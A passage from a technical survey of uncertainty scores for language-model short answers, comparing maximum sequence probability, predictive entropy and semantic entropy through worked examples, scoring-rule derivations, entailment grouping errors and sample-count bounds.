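Take two questions, A and B, and suppose the model is surer of its meaning on A, so that $P_A > P_B$. MSP puts them in the opposite order only if $P_A w_A < P_B w_B$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A} > \frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

The wording shares have to differ by a larger factor than the cluster probabilities do. The table works through three cases.

| Question A | Question B | Order by MSP |
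|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | reversed |
| 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | kept |
| 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | kept |

In the top row, the wording shares differ by a factor of 2, more than the factor of 1.5 between the cluster probabilities. In the middle row, the shares differ by a factor of only 1.11. The bottom row has as much rewording as the top row, and has it on both questions, but the order stays the same because the shares are equal.

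Logarithms make the same point more directly:

$$-\log \text{MSP} = -\log P - \log w$$

Wording adds a penalty of $-\log w$ to each question's score. If the penalty is the same everywhere, it drops out of any ranking, however large it is. Paraphrases can do harm only when the wording share varies between questions. (Predictive entropy has a similar property. If every meaning carried the same amount of wording uncertainty on every question, it would equal semantic entropy plus a constant.)

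The five invented questions used earlier to illustrate AUROC show roughly how large the effect is. Canberra, marked right, had a G-NLL of 0.357, and question C, marked wrong, had 0.70. If only Canberra splits into two equal wordings, its score rises to 1.050, above C's, and AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.67. If all five answers split evenly, every score rises by 0.693 and AUROC stays at 0.83. A milder split in Canberra alone also leaves AUROC unchanged, as long as its wording share stays above 0.71.

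Some reversals are harmless. Swapping two right answers leaves AUROC unchanged, and swapping a right answer with a wrong one can raise it if the model gave the wrong one higher confidence. Variation in wording share is therefore necessary for harm but not sufficient.

The most likely string may not belong to the most likely answer. If the model spread Canberra's 0.70 evenly over four wordings, each would have 0.175, and the most likely string would be "Sydney" at 0.20. MSP would then score Sydney instead of Canberra, and a system that showed its most likely string would be wrong. The top cluster is guaranteed to contain the top string if its wording share exceeds the runner-up's probability divided by its own. Here that threshold is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, so Canberra would still contain the top string with three equal wordings (a share of 0.33) but not with four (0.25).

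*Surface Form Competition* prompted *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), which shows that in multiple choice, alternative wordings can't change which option the model picks if all strings outside the listed options together hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. Suppose the top two have 0.50 and 0.30 and the unlisted strings hold 0.15 in total. Even if every unlisted string were a rewording of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach only 0.45. The derivation above is about the order of different questions rather than the choice of answer within one question, but both results depend on how much probability alternative wordings can take away.

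### What prompts fix and what they leave open

The prompts in short-answer experiments do a lot to keep the wording share steady. Solved examples show the model that an answer is a bare name or number, so sentences such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" become very unlikely. An instruction to answer as briefly as possible has a similar but weaker effect on a chat model.

Neither has to bring the wording share close to 1. Many models sometimes add a full stop, so the same answer can appear as two strings. If a model adds one 40% of the time whatever the question, the wording share is at most 0.6 for every question. The ranking doesn't suffer, because a formatting habit like this is unrelated to the question.

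Names of people are more of a problem because they can be given in full or as a surname alone. The TriviaQA prompt that Kuhn and colleagues used contains ten solved examples, including "Crawford" for Joan Crawford and "James Stewart" for another film star. Given both examples, a model could reasonably answer a question about the light bulb with either "Edison" or "Thomas Edison". A question about a river usually offers no such choice. If so, the wording share will tend to be lower for people than for rivers, and likelihood will rate answers about people as less certain only because their wording varies.

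Other variants also depend on the kind of answer. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses a language model to group short answers, with instructions that list pairs to treat as the same, such as "1992" and "nineteen ninety-two", or "22 episodes" and "22". Answers can also differ in their units. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which deals with merging duplicate questions and answers, gives the Statue of Liberty's height as both "305 feet" and "93 meters". A model may also add unrequested context. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" as answers to the same question.

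A model can put most of its probability on one wording even when an answer has several. Kuhn and colleagues use "Thomas Edison." and "Edison." to illustrate a model that is sure of the answer but unsure of the wording, yet they report a gap of 0.90 between the two probabilities. Taken at face value, that gap leaves at most 0.05 for "Edison.", so the wording share is at least 0.90 and even this example has one main wording.

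The *CoCoA* paper criticizes likelihood because models give very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning. For a greedy answer, this difference often helps. If "Canberra" has probability 0.69 and "It's Canberra" has 0.01, the wording share is 0.99 and MSP is almost exactly the probability of the meaning. The difference does more harm when the system shows the user a randomly sampled answer, because the sample may be the 0.01 wording.

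### How often models reword short answers

The wording share is hard to measure directly because nobody can list every way of saying Canberra, but repeated sampling can give a lower bound. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) ran eight open-weight models from four families on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and compared each greedy answer with a sample drawn at temperature 0.8. The comparison ignored capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise required an exact match. When the greedy answer was correct, the sample matched it 91% of the time on TriviaQA and 83% of the time on NQ-Open.

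A sample matches the greedy string with probability $P \times w$. Since $P$ can't exceed 1, under those conditions the average wording share $w$ must be at least 0.91 on the correctly answered TriviaQA questions and 0.83 on the NQ-Open ones. The true averages are probably higher, because some of the mismatches are changes of answer. The samples were right 66.4% of the time on TriviaQA, compared with 68.6% for the greedy answers, and 25.1% of the time on NQ-Open, compared with 26.2%. After allowing for those losses, rewordings that the marking would accept can account for at most about 6 of the 9 points of mismatch on TriviaQA and 13 of the 17 on NQ-Open.

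These averages are reassuring, but they can hide a minority of badly split answers. An average of 0.91 would allow up to 18% of the questions to have a wording share of one half or less, and an average of 0.83 would allow up to 34%. Chejarla's comparison also ignored added full stops, which lower MSP. A temperature of 0.8 concentrates probability on the most likely strings, so the wording share could be somewhat lower at temperature 1, which researchers normally use to compute sequence probability.

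The evidence is much less clear for wrong answers. When the greedy answer was wrong, a sample repeated the same string 46% of the time on TriviaQA and 41% on NQ-Open, but a mismatch there could easily be a different guess rather than the same guess in other words. If wrong answers do have lower wording shares, perhaps because a model that is guessing has no settled way to phrase its guess, then wording would help MSP by further lowering the probabilities of wrong answers.

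An older hint comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who tested ways of marking a 30-billion-parameter model's answers. On TriviaQA, the model got 50.6% right when an answer needed only a modest overlap with the reference, but 39.4% when it needed an exact match. So about 22% of the answers accepted under the looser rule differed from the reference in some way. That figure compares the model's wording with the dataset's, so it can overstate how much the model varies its own wording. A model that always writes "Edison" where the reference has "Thomas Edison" fails the exact match every time, but its wording share can still be 1.

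### Grouping by meaning adds errors of its own

Where rewording is rare, merging answers by meaning helps little, and any mistake the entailment model makes worsens the score. Suppose all ten samples mean Canberra but the entailment model wrongly puts one of them in its own cluster. Discrete semantic entropy, which counts samples, rises from 0 to 0.325 nats. Now suppose the samples are seven Canberras, two Sydneys and a Melbourne, and the entailment model wrongly merges Sydney with Canberra. The entropy falls from 0.802 to 0.325 nats. The two questions now get the same score, even though the answering model is certain only on the first.

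Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled cases from each dataset. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. Grouping ten samples that all mean the same takes nine comparisons, so if errors on TriviaQA were independent, about half of such questions would have at least one error. The real proportion is probably lower, since many short samples are identical strings, which are easy to match. The model is also less accurate when the samples don't make sense. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical combinations of words, its accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 cases.

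Short answers are hard for entailment models to compare because a bare name isn't a statement. "Paris" can't entail "The capital of France is Paris" without the question, so Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* does the same before embedding answers, because "London" alone is ambiguous. But in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a template with the question and answer lowered the entailment scores even of nearly identical answers, which inflated the entropy. The paper's explanation is that the entailment model wasn't trained on text in that format. The paper therefore drops the template, which brings back the ambiguity.

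Lamb and colleagues report that standard entailment models often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as equal, but can treat "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988", which are a day apart, as the same date. Before grouping answers, they convert numbers to digits and dates to a standard format, using string operations that need no judgement about meaning.

Extra detail in an answer causes a different kind of error. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, sampled 20 answers to each of many NQ-Open questions, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. One pair was "Charles Darwin." and a full sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The entailment model gave 1,000 of these pairs an average score of only 0.29 out of 1. It averaged 0.27 on 1,000 pairs that each combined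 a correct sentence with the bare reference answer.

The entailment model correctly finds that the short answer about Darwin doesn't imply the date. But mutual entailment is the wrong test here, because it checks whether two texts contain the same information, not whether they give the same answer to the question. The Australian question in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* is a real example. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented history or statistics, and the normalised entropy reached its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed on the city. Extracting a short answer from each sample before grouping solved the problem.

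Hoche and colleagues also measured how much semantic entropy improves when answers are compared more accurately. They gave three models of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters 1,000 TriviaQA questions with no instruction to be brief. With the usual entailment model, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.67, 0.46 (worse than guessing) and 0.60. When they replaced the entailment model with an encoder trained to recognise when two texts give the same answer to a question, the AUROCs on the same samples rose to 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83. The comparison method was therefore the main limit on semantic entropy when answer length was unrestricted. Bare names would leave less room for improvement, because they contain less extra text that could cause the entailment model to make errors.

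Entailment models can judge equivalence well despite the errors above. *SePer* (2025), which measures how much retrieved documents help a model answer, reports that entailment matches human judgements of equivalence much better than lexical matching does, and nearly as well as GPT-4. A method that is better at recognising paraphrases can still produce a worse uncertainty score if there are few paraphrases and it sometimes merges answers that differ.

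Chejarla made the most direct comparison of string matching and entailment on short answers. The main experiments grouped answers by matching strings after the light clean-up described above. Replacing this with a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale across TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Among 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% were clearly wrong. Chejarla did not test whether those merges caused the drop, and presents the result as specific to that entailment model. Chejarla also marked answers against lists of accepted strings, which may have favoured string matching. Even so, the result fits the high match rates on the same two datasets. When a correct answer comes back in the same words about nine times in ten, comparing strings already catches most of the agreement.

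## Why the top answer's probability predicts errors, and when it cannot

Entropy and maximum sequence probability (MSP) can disagree when there are at least three possible answers, even if each answer has only one wording. This is because MSP depends only on the probability of the model's most likely answer, usually the one the system shows, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the possible answers. The tests check only whether the shown answer is wrong.

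### Two questions that the scores rank differently

Suppose question A has a top answer with probability 0.60 and eight rivals with 0.05 each, while question B has two answers with 0.50 each. The entropy is 1.505 nats for A and 0.693 for B, so entropy ranks A as far less certain. But if these probabilities are the answers' real chances of being right, the system will be right 60% of the time on A and 50% on B. MSP ranks the two questions correctly because it uses only the top answer's probability, and how the other 0.40 is split among A's rivals doesn't change the chance that the top answer is right.

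AUROC rewards the MSP order, though not by much. If errors on the two questions are independent, A is right and B wrong 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the time. Ranking A as more certain therefore wins three of every five right-wrong pairs. For any two questions, the difference between these chances is

$$p_A(1-p_B) - p_B(1-p_A) = p_A - p_B$$

so the question with the higher top probability should always rank as more certain.

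Consistency scores can rank A and B as entropy does or as MSP does. With many samples, and a similarity of 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise, the degree-matrix score approaches one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. That is 0.62 for A and 0.50 for B, the same order as entropy. Disagreement with the shown answer approaches 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, the same order as MSP. The order here depends on whether a score measures the shown answer or the whole spread of answers, not on whether it uses sampling.

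### Chow's rule

The case for using the top probability is older than language models. In the 1950s the engineer C. K. Chow studied when a machine that reads characters should give no answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and $d$ for passing the question to a person. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty for showing it is $1-p$. The machine should therefore choose the most probable answer, and show it only if $1-p$ is less than $d$. This rule uses only the highest probability in the distribution.

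If $d$ is 0.45, the system should answer A, at an expected loss of 0.40, and decline to answer B, for a total of 0.85. A cut-off on entropy can't produce that decision, because any cut-off that accepts A also accepts B. The lowest total possible with a cut-off is 0.90, from answering both questions or neither.

Tests of uncertainty scores usually plot the average loss on the kept answers as the system rejects more of them, rather than fixing a penalty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that the expected area under such a curve is smallest when the system keeps answers in order of their expected loss, lowest first. The expected number of errors among $k$ kept answers is the sum of their $1-p$ values, and keeping the $k$ answers with the highest $p$ minimizes that sum. The same ordering does this for every $k$, so it is best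 for the whole curve. PRR measures the same kind of curve, so the argument applies to it too.

### From scoring rules to uncertainty scores

Aichberger and colleagues derive the top probability differently, in a way that also explains where entropy comes from. A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a penalty once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by announcing probabilities they don't believe. The corresponding uncertainty score is the average penalty when the outcome is drawn from the model's own distribution. This is the penalty to expect even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

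The logarithmic score charges $-\log p(y)$ when the outcome is $y$. Weighting each penalty by the probability of its outcome gives

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] = H(x)$$

which is predictive entropy. The zero-one score charges nothing if the outcome is the most likely answer $y^*$ and 1 if it is anything else. Its average is the total probability of everything else:

$$\sum_{y \neq y^*} p(y \mid x) = 1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

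which is one minus MSP. Hofman and colleagues include a third common rule, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome. It yields one minus the sum of squared probabilities, the quantity that the degree-matrix score approaches.

| Scoring rule | Resulting uncertainty score | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Entropy | 1.505 | 0.693 |
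| Brier | One minus the sum of squared probabilities | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Zero-one | One minus the top probability | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is 3.00 nats when one of the rivals to A's top answer occurs, because each rival was so improbable. For B, the penalty is at most 0.69 nats whichever outcome occurs. The zero-one score gives every miss the same penalty of 1, as does a test that marks answers only as right or wrong.

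Taking the negative logarithm of the top probability gives the min-entropy, which belongs to a family of entropies that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced:

$$H_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_y p(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more weight to the most probable answers, and in the limit only the top one counts. Question B stays at 0.693 because its two answers are equally likely. Question A falls from 1.505 to 0.968 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.764 at 3 and 0.681 at 4, and ends at 0.511, so it drops below B between 3 and 4. Entropy and MSP therefore come from the same formula with different values of $\alpha$, which helps explain why they agree on so many questions.

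The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, which means that some dishonest forecasts get the same expected score as the honest one. A forecaster who believes A's top answer has probability 0.60 can announce 0.99 and expect the same score. This would be a serious problem in training, but language models are trained to predict text with the logarithmic score, and the zero-one score is used only afterwards, to rank the answers.

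The full derivation by Aichberger and colleagues also covers doubt about whether the model is the right one. It averages the penalty over all the models that the training data could support, which adds a term. Under the zero-one score, this term is the probability the model gives to its own top answer minus the average probability it gives to the top answers of all those models. Suppose the data support two models equally well. One gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.20, and the other has Sydney as its top answer. The extra term for the first model is 0.70 − (0.70 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25, which raises its uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.55. Computing this average is impractical for models with billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues drop the term, as most work on entropy scores does, and the remaining score measures only the spread of one model's answers.

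### Matching the score to the task

Hofman and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty score should come from the same rule as the penalty. They trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict forest cover type. They drew rejection curves under all three penalties, using each of the three scores to decide what to reject. The score that matched the penalty did best, most noticeably under the zero-one penalty.

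The experiment involved no language model, and the advantage may be smaller on short answers. When questions have only two possible answers, the three scores always rank them in the same order. Hofman and colleagues report that the differences can also be minimal when only a few classes are in doubt, as on a standard set of small images. Many trivia questions probably have only a few answers in doubt, since Kuhn and colleagues found few distinct meanings among ten samples when the model was right. If so, theory predicts a small lead for MSP over entropy, consistent with the mostly small leads in the G-NLL study.

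The zero-one score can be the wrong choice for other tasks. Hofman and colleagues also tested how well they could detect pictures from outside the training data by measuring disagreement among several image classifiers. In one comparison, the measure based on the logarithmic score had an AUROC of 0.860, while the one based on the zero-one score had an AUROC of 0.762. The argument for MSP therefore applies to error prediction and doesn't show that MSP measures uncertainty better in general.

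### Searching harder for the top answer

If the top answer's probability is what predicts errors, a better search for that answer should improve the prediction. Aichberger and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA by generating one answer per question and using its negative log-probability as the score. They generated the answer by random sampling at different temperatures, by greedy decoding, or by beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and can therefore find more probable strings. Greedy decoding predicted errors significantly better than random sampling, and beam search did slightly better still.

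The gap between random sampling and greedy decoding is weaker evidence than it looks. The evaluation appears to always mark the greedy answer, so a random sample's probability may belong to a different answer from the one being marked. In the Australian example, the greedy answer is Canberra, but three times in ten the sample would be Sydney or Melbourne, which have much higher uncertainty scores. Random sampling is therefore a one-sample estimate of predictive entropy, and its poor result reflects noise as well as the choice of quantity.

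The gain from beam search is harder to attribute to noise, since both searches are deterministic. But Chow's rule doesn't quite predict it. When beam search finds a different string from the marked answer, that string's probability should be a worse guide to whether the marked answer is correct. Differences in wording may explain the gain. If greedy decoding writes "Thomas Edison" and beam search finds the more probable "Edison", the second string's probability is closer to the model's total probability for Edison across all wordings.

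### Strings or meanings

The zero-one argument justifies using the top string only if each string is a separate answer. A marker who accepts both "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" is penalising meanings, so the derivation should run over meaning clusters, and it then gives

$$1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

Aichberger and colleagues call $\max_c p(c \mid x)$ the maximum cluster probability. It is the $P$ in the earlier formula MSP = $P \times w$, so it doesn't fall when an answer's probability is split between wordings.

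| | Over strings | Over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy |
| Zero-one score | Maximum sequence probability | Maximum cluster probability |

The table suggests why MSP and semantic entropy could perform about equally well. Semantic entropy handles paraphrases correctly but applies a penalty that the test doesn't use. MSP applies the same penalty as the test but counts paraphrases as different answers, which does little harm on short answers with one main wording. Predictive entropy has both defects, which is consistent with its weak results in most of the earlier comparisons.

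No one-pass method is known for computing the maximum cluster probability. A model generates strings, so finding the most likely meaning requires sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, which takes as much computation as semantic entropy. Aichberger and colleagues leave open whether an efficient approximation exists and how closely MSP tracks the cluster probability. A simple estimate is the fraction of samples that agree with the shown answer, which is 0.70 for Canberra. This fraction equals one minus the disagreement score from the *CoCoA* paper when similarity is all or nothing. If the theory is right, scores of this kind are the sampling methods with the best chance of beating MSP, and MSP's win over semantic entropy is only weak evidence of how it would compare with them.

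### From the model's probabilities to the truth

The derivation assumes that outcomes come from the model's own distribution. One minus the top probability is therefore the chance that a fresh sample would differ from the top answer, not the chance that the top answer is false. Using it to predict errors means assuming that more probable answers are more often right. The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this, since only their order matters.

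Even well-calibrated probabilities wouldn't guarantee that MSP is the best score, because calibration is an average over many questions. Among questions with a top probability of 0.60, the model might be wrong more often when there are eight weak alternative answers than when there is one strong one, perhaps because a long list of guesses is a sign of ignorance. Entropy would then carry information that MSP lacks. How often this happens has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the scoring rules.

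*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why uncertainty scores usually work when a question has one right answer. It measures the model's error as $-\log p(\text{right answer})$, which grows as the model gives that answer less probability. The paper's theorems concern entropy, but the reasoning is easiest to follow with the top answer's probability. High uncertainty guarantees a sizeable error because the right answer can't be more probable than the top answer. If the top answer has probability 0.40, for example, the error is at least 0.916 nats.

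Low uncertainty comes with a weaker guarantee, because the model may be confident in the wrong answer. The model's average error limits how often this can happen. Suppose the model gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.95 on 80% of questions. Each time such an answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, so the error is at least 3.00 nats. If the average error over all questions is 0.6 nats, confident mistakes can make up at most 0.6 / 3.00 = 20% of all questions, or a quarter of the confident answers. With an average error of 1.5 nats, the bound rises to about 63% of the confident answers, which is too high to be useful. A low average error therefore keeps confident mistakes from being very common, but the bound doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

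### Confident errors

Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and assigns probability 0.95 to Sydney and 0.05 to Canberra. MSP is 0.95 and the entropy is only 0.199 nats. Ten samples would all name Sydney 60% of the time. A thousand samples would measure the 0.95 more precisely, but they would not show that the answer is wrong.

*Position*, a 2026 paper, argues that current methods are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". Its central complaint is that most scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so they miss false answers that the model gives consistently. The criticism also applies to single-answer probabilities, which involve no clustering but still come entirely from the model's own output.

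*The DECK Taxonomy* divides false answers into four groups by whether the samples agree and whether the token probabilities are high. The group called "Entrenched" presumably covers errors that are both consistent and confident. When only one of the two conditions holds, a sampling-based score can flag an error that a probability-based score misses, or the reverse, so two scores with the same AUROC may catch partly different errors.

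*Uncovering Confident Failures* adds a term for how much the answers of a few models of similar size differ in meaning, beyond the variation within each model. This term approximates the one that Aichberger and colleagues drop from their derivation. The comparison would expose the Sydney mistake if the other models favour Canberra, but not if they all learned the same mistake from similar training text.

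### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure occurs when the model spreads its probability over several correct answers. Suppose a question has four correct answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The entropy and the negative logarithm of MSP are then both 1.386 nats. Ten samples would probably contain three or four different answers, so uncertainty scores based on consistency would be high too. Yet any answer the system shows is correct. Semantic entropy doesn't help, because the four answers mean different things.

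Tomov and colleagues give the real example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They also prove that no calculation on the model's output distribution can solve the problem. In the example above, the model's distribution has no error if all four answers are right and equally common, but an error of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, if only one is right. MSP, entropy and every other function of that distribution give the same value in both cases, and drawing more samples only estimates the distribution more accurately.

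*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with matched questions. It takes a dataset of questions with several answers and turns each question into three versions. The first has one right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential context, so the right response is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 helped write the questions, and human annotators checked and edited them, which left 539 sets of three. Four open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged the answers.

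The table shows PRR averaged over the five models, with rejection capped at 75% of the answers. The last column mixes the one-answer questions with the underspecified ones.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
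| Degree-matrix score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Sequence probability and semantic entropy both lose about 0.16 when a question has several right answers, and the gap between them barely changes, from 0.009 to 0.012. The models were about equally accurate on both kinds of question, so difficulty doesn't explain the drop. But for Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, four and seven of the 16 tested scores, respectively, did slightly better when several answers were right.

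Sequence probability beat predictive entropy in all 33 comparisons from earlier studies, but in these averages it trails by less than 0.01 in every column. This supports the view that the two scores perform about equally more than the view that sequence probability is better.

When a question was underspecified, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Sampling doesn't solve this problem either, because the samples tend to use the same interpretation.

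Ambiguity also weakens the scores on real user questions. AmbigQA takes queries from Natural Questions and marks those with several plausible answers, such as "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, passed each uncertainty score through a small network trained to predict errors. For Qwen3 14B, the PRR with MSP fell from 0.599 on unambiguous questions to 0.324 on ambiguous ones, and the PRR with semantic entropy fell from 0.538 to 0.296.

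Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that MSP often beats semantic entropy on ambiguous datasets, but their AmbigQA results give this only limited support. With AlignScore as the correctness measure, MSP does better for Qwen3 14B and semantic entropy does better for the other four models. Their yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence support the claim more strongly, but that test set has only 100 questions.

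*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the dataset behind the matched questions, reports that AUROC falls much more from single-answer to multi-answer questions on its own world-knowledge set than on AmbigQA. Its explanation is that most ambiguous questions still call for one answer, so a model can pick an interpretation and concentrate its probability there. TriviaQA also contains ambiguous questions, about 16% of the total according to Staliūnaitė and colleagues.

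Information from outside the answer distribution can help somewhat. In the same study, the uncertainty scores of Llama-3.1 8B were almost useless for telling ambiguous AmbigQA questions from clear ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 or 0.55, while the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. Adding a prediction of ambiguity to the Qwen3 14B error predictor raised its overall PRR from 0.421 to 0.513 with semantic entropy and from 0.483 to 0.512 with MSP. But this requires training data with ambiguity labels, which neither score needs alone.

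### How a shared ceiling produces parity

Errors that both families miss also make the families look more alike. Suppose 40% of a model's wrong answers are confident errors with the same range of scores as its right answers. Any score based on the model's output can then do no better than a coin toss at telling these errors from right answers. If one score has an AUROC of 0.90 on the remaining errors, its overall AUROC is

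$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.90 = 0.74$$

A score that reaches 0.84 on the remaining errors gets 0.704 overall. The gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.036, and even a score that was perfect on the remaining errors would reach only 0.80 overall. With standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02, as in the judge-marked part of the G-NLL study, the smaller gap could easily look like a tie. Right answers that look uncertain, such as those to the fire triangle question, similarly narrow the gap.

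Results from Tomov and colleagues show this kind of compression. They added estimates of how often each answer occurs in Wikipedia to MAQA and AmbigQA, then tested how well the scores rank questions by the distance between the model's answer distribution and those frequencies. The measure works like AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, semantic entropy averages 0.82 over six open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and MSP averages 0.75. On the extended MAQA, they average 0.55 and 0.53. Semantic entropy's lead shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02 because both scores are close to chance. This distance differs from ordinary answer error, and computing it over meaning clusters may favour semantic entropy, but the narrowing doesn't depend on which score leads.

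A shared ceiling can't fully explain the parity on short answers, because it can shrink a gap but not reverse it, and MSP does better in some comparisons. Semantic density also did clearly better than both scores on the one-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, so neither had reached the ceiling there. The confidence that GPT-4.1 stated in words reached a PRR of 0.855, about twice the figure for Llama-3.1 8B. The limit on scores computed from a model's answer distribution doesn't apply to its stated confidence, which isn't a function of that distribution.

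## What extra samples add, and what they cost

As the number of samples grows, the share that agrees with the shown answer approaches the probability of that answer's meaning, which is in theory the quantity to use for predicting errors. But most systems draw only about ten samples, which give a poor estimate of that probability.

### The error in ten samples

If Canberra has probability 0.70, the share of Canberras among $M = 10$ samples has a standard error of

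$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10}} = 0.145$$

If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, ten sampled answers will include it exactly seven times only 27% of the time. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. G-NLL has no sampling error because it is calculated directly from the model's probability for the string.

The noise matters only if it changes the order of the questions. Suppose the top answer has probability 0.90 on one question and 0.70 on another. With ten samples per question, the top answer's frequency ranks the two questions correctly 81% of the time, ties them 12% of the time and reverses them 7% of the time.

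Counting matching samples works much less well when the model is nearly certain. If an answer has probability 0.95, all ten samples are identical 60% of the time, and at 0.99 they are identical 90% of the time. Two such questions get the same count in 57% of cases, and separating them by two standard errors would take about 140 samples each. Negative log-probability separates them after one answer each, at 0.051 nats for the first and 0.010 for the second. If these probabilities are the real chances of being right, the answer at 0.95 is wrong five times as often as the one at 0.99.

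When all ten samples are identical, discrete semantic entropy, the degree-matrix score and disagreement with the given answer are all zero. Ordinary semantic entropy is also zero, because it usually rescales the observed probabilities to add up to 1. Predictive entropy need not be zero, because it averages the samples' negative log-probabilities. However, it is sensitive to rare answers. In the Australian example, each "Melbourne" sample adds more than six times as much to the average as a "Canberra" sample. With ten samples, the estimate has a standard error of 0.22, compared with a true value of 0.80.

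### How many samples would be enough

Aichberger and colleagues prove a theorem that compares the two estimation problems. The first is to estimate the top answer's log-probability by drawing $N$ random samples and keeping the most probable one. Let $P_\epsilon$ be the total probability of all strings whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best. One sample misses this group with probability $1-P_\epsilon$, so all $N$ miss it with probability $(1-P_\epsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-NP_\epsilon}$. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, it is enough to have

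$$N \ge \frac{1}{P_\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

The second problem is to estimate predictive entropy, which is an average over all strings. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives

$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest log-probabilities of any string. The first bound depends on how much probability the best strings hold, and the second on how far apart the best and worst strings are.

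For Australia, with an allowed error of 0.1 nats and a 5% chance of failure, the first bound gives 5 samples and the second gives 699. If the log-probabilities spanned 30 nats, as they easily could in a real model, the second bound would rise to about 166,000.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, which may be more than necessary. Three samples find Canberra 97% of the time, and about 190 would normally be enough to estimate the entropy. The theorem also assumes random sampling, so its guarantee doesn't cover greedy decoding. The first bound is only useful when the best strings have a good share of the probability. If their total probability were 0.001, the bound would be about 3,000 samples.

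The full theorem also covers sampling from an altered distribution, for example at a lower temperature. This helps find the top answer because likely strings come up more often. When estimating entropy, each sample needs a weight to correct for the change, and the bound grows with the square of the largest possible weight.

Aichberger and colleagues tested greedy decoding in a simulation, and the results agree with the theorem. On the simulation's 2,000 artificial distributions, entropy estimates based on several samples still varied considerably. Further tests used one fixed distribution for each combination of vocabulary size (20 or 100 tokens) and length (two to four tokens). Greedy decoding found the exact maximum in all but one, where a beam search with two candidates found it. These lengths are close to those of TriviaQA's reference answers, so the simulation is more informative about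 short answers than about sentences.

### Replacing random samples with a beam

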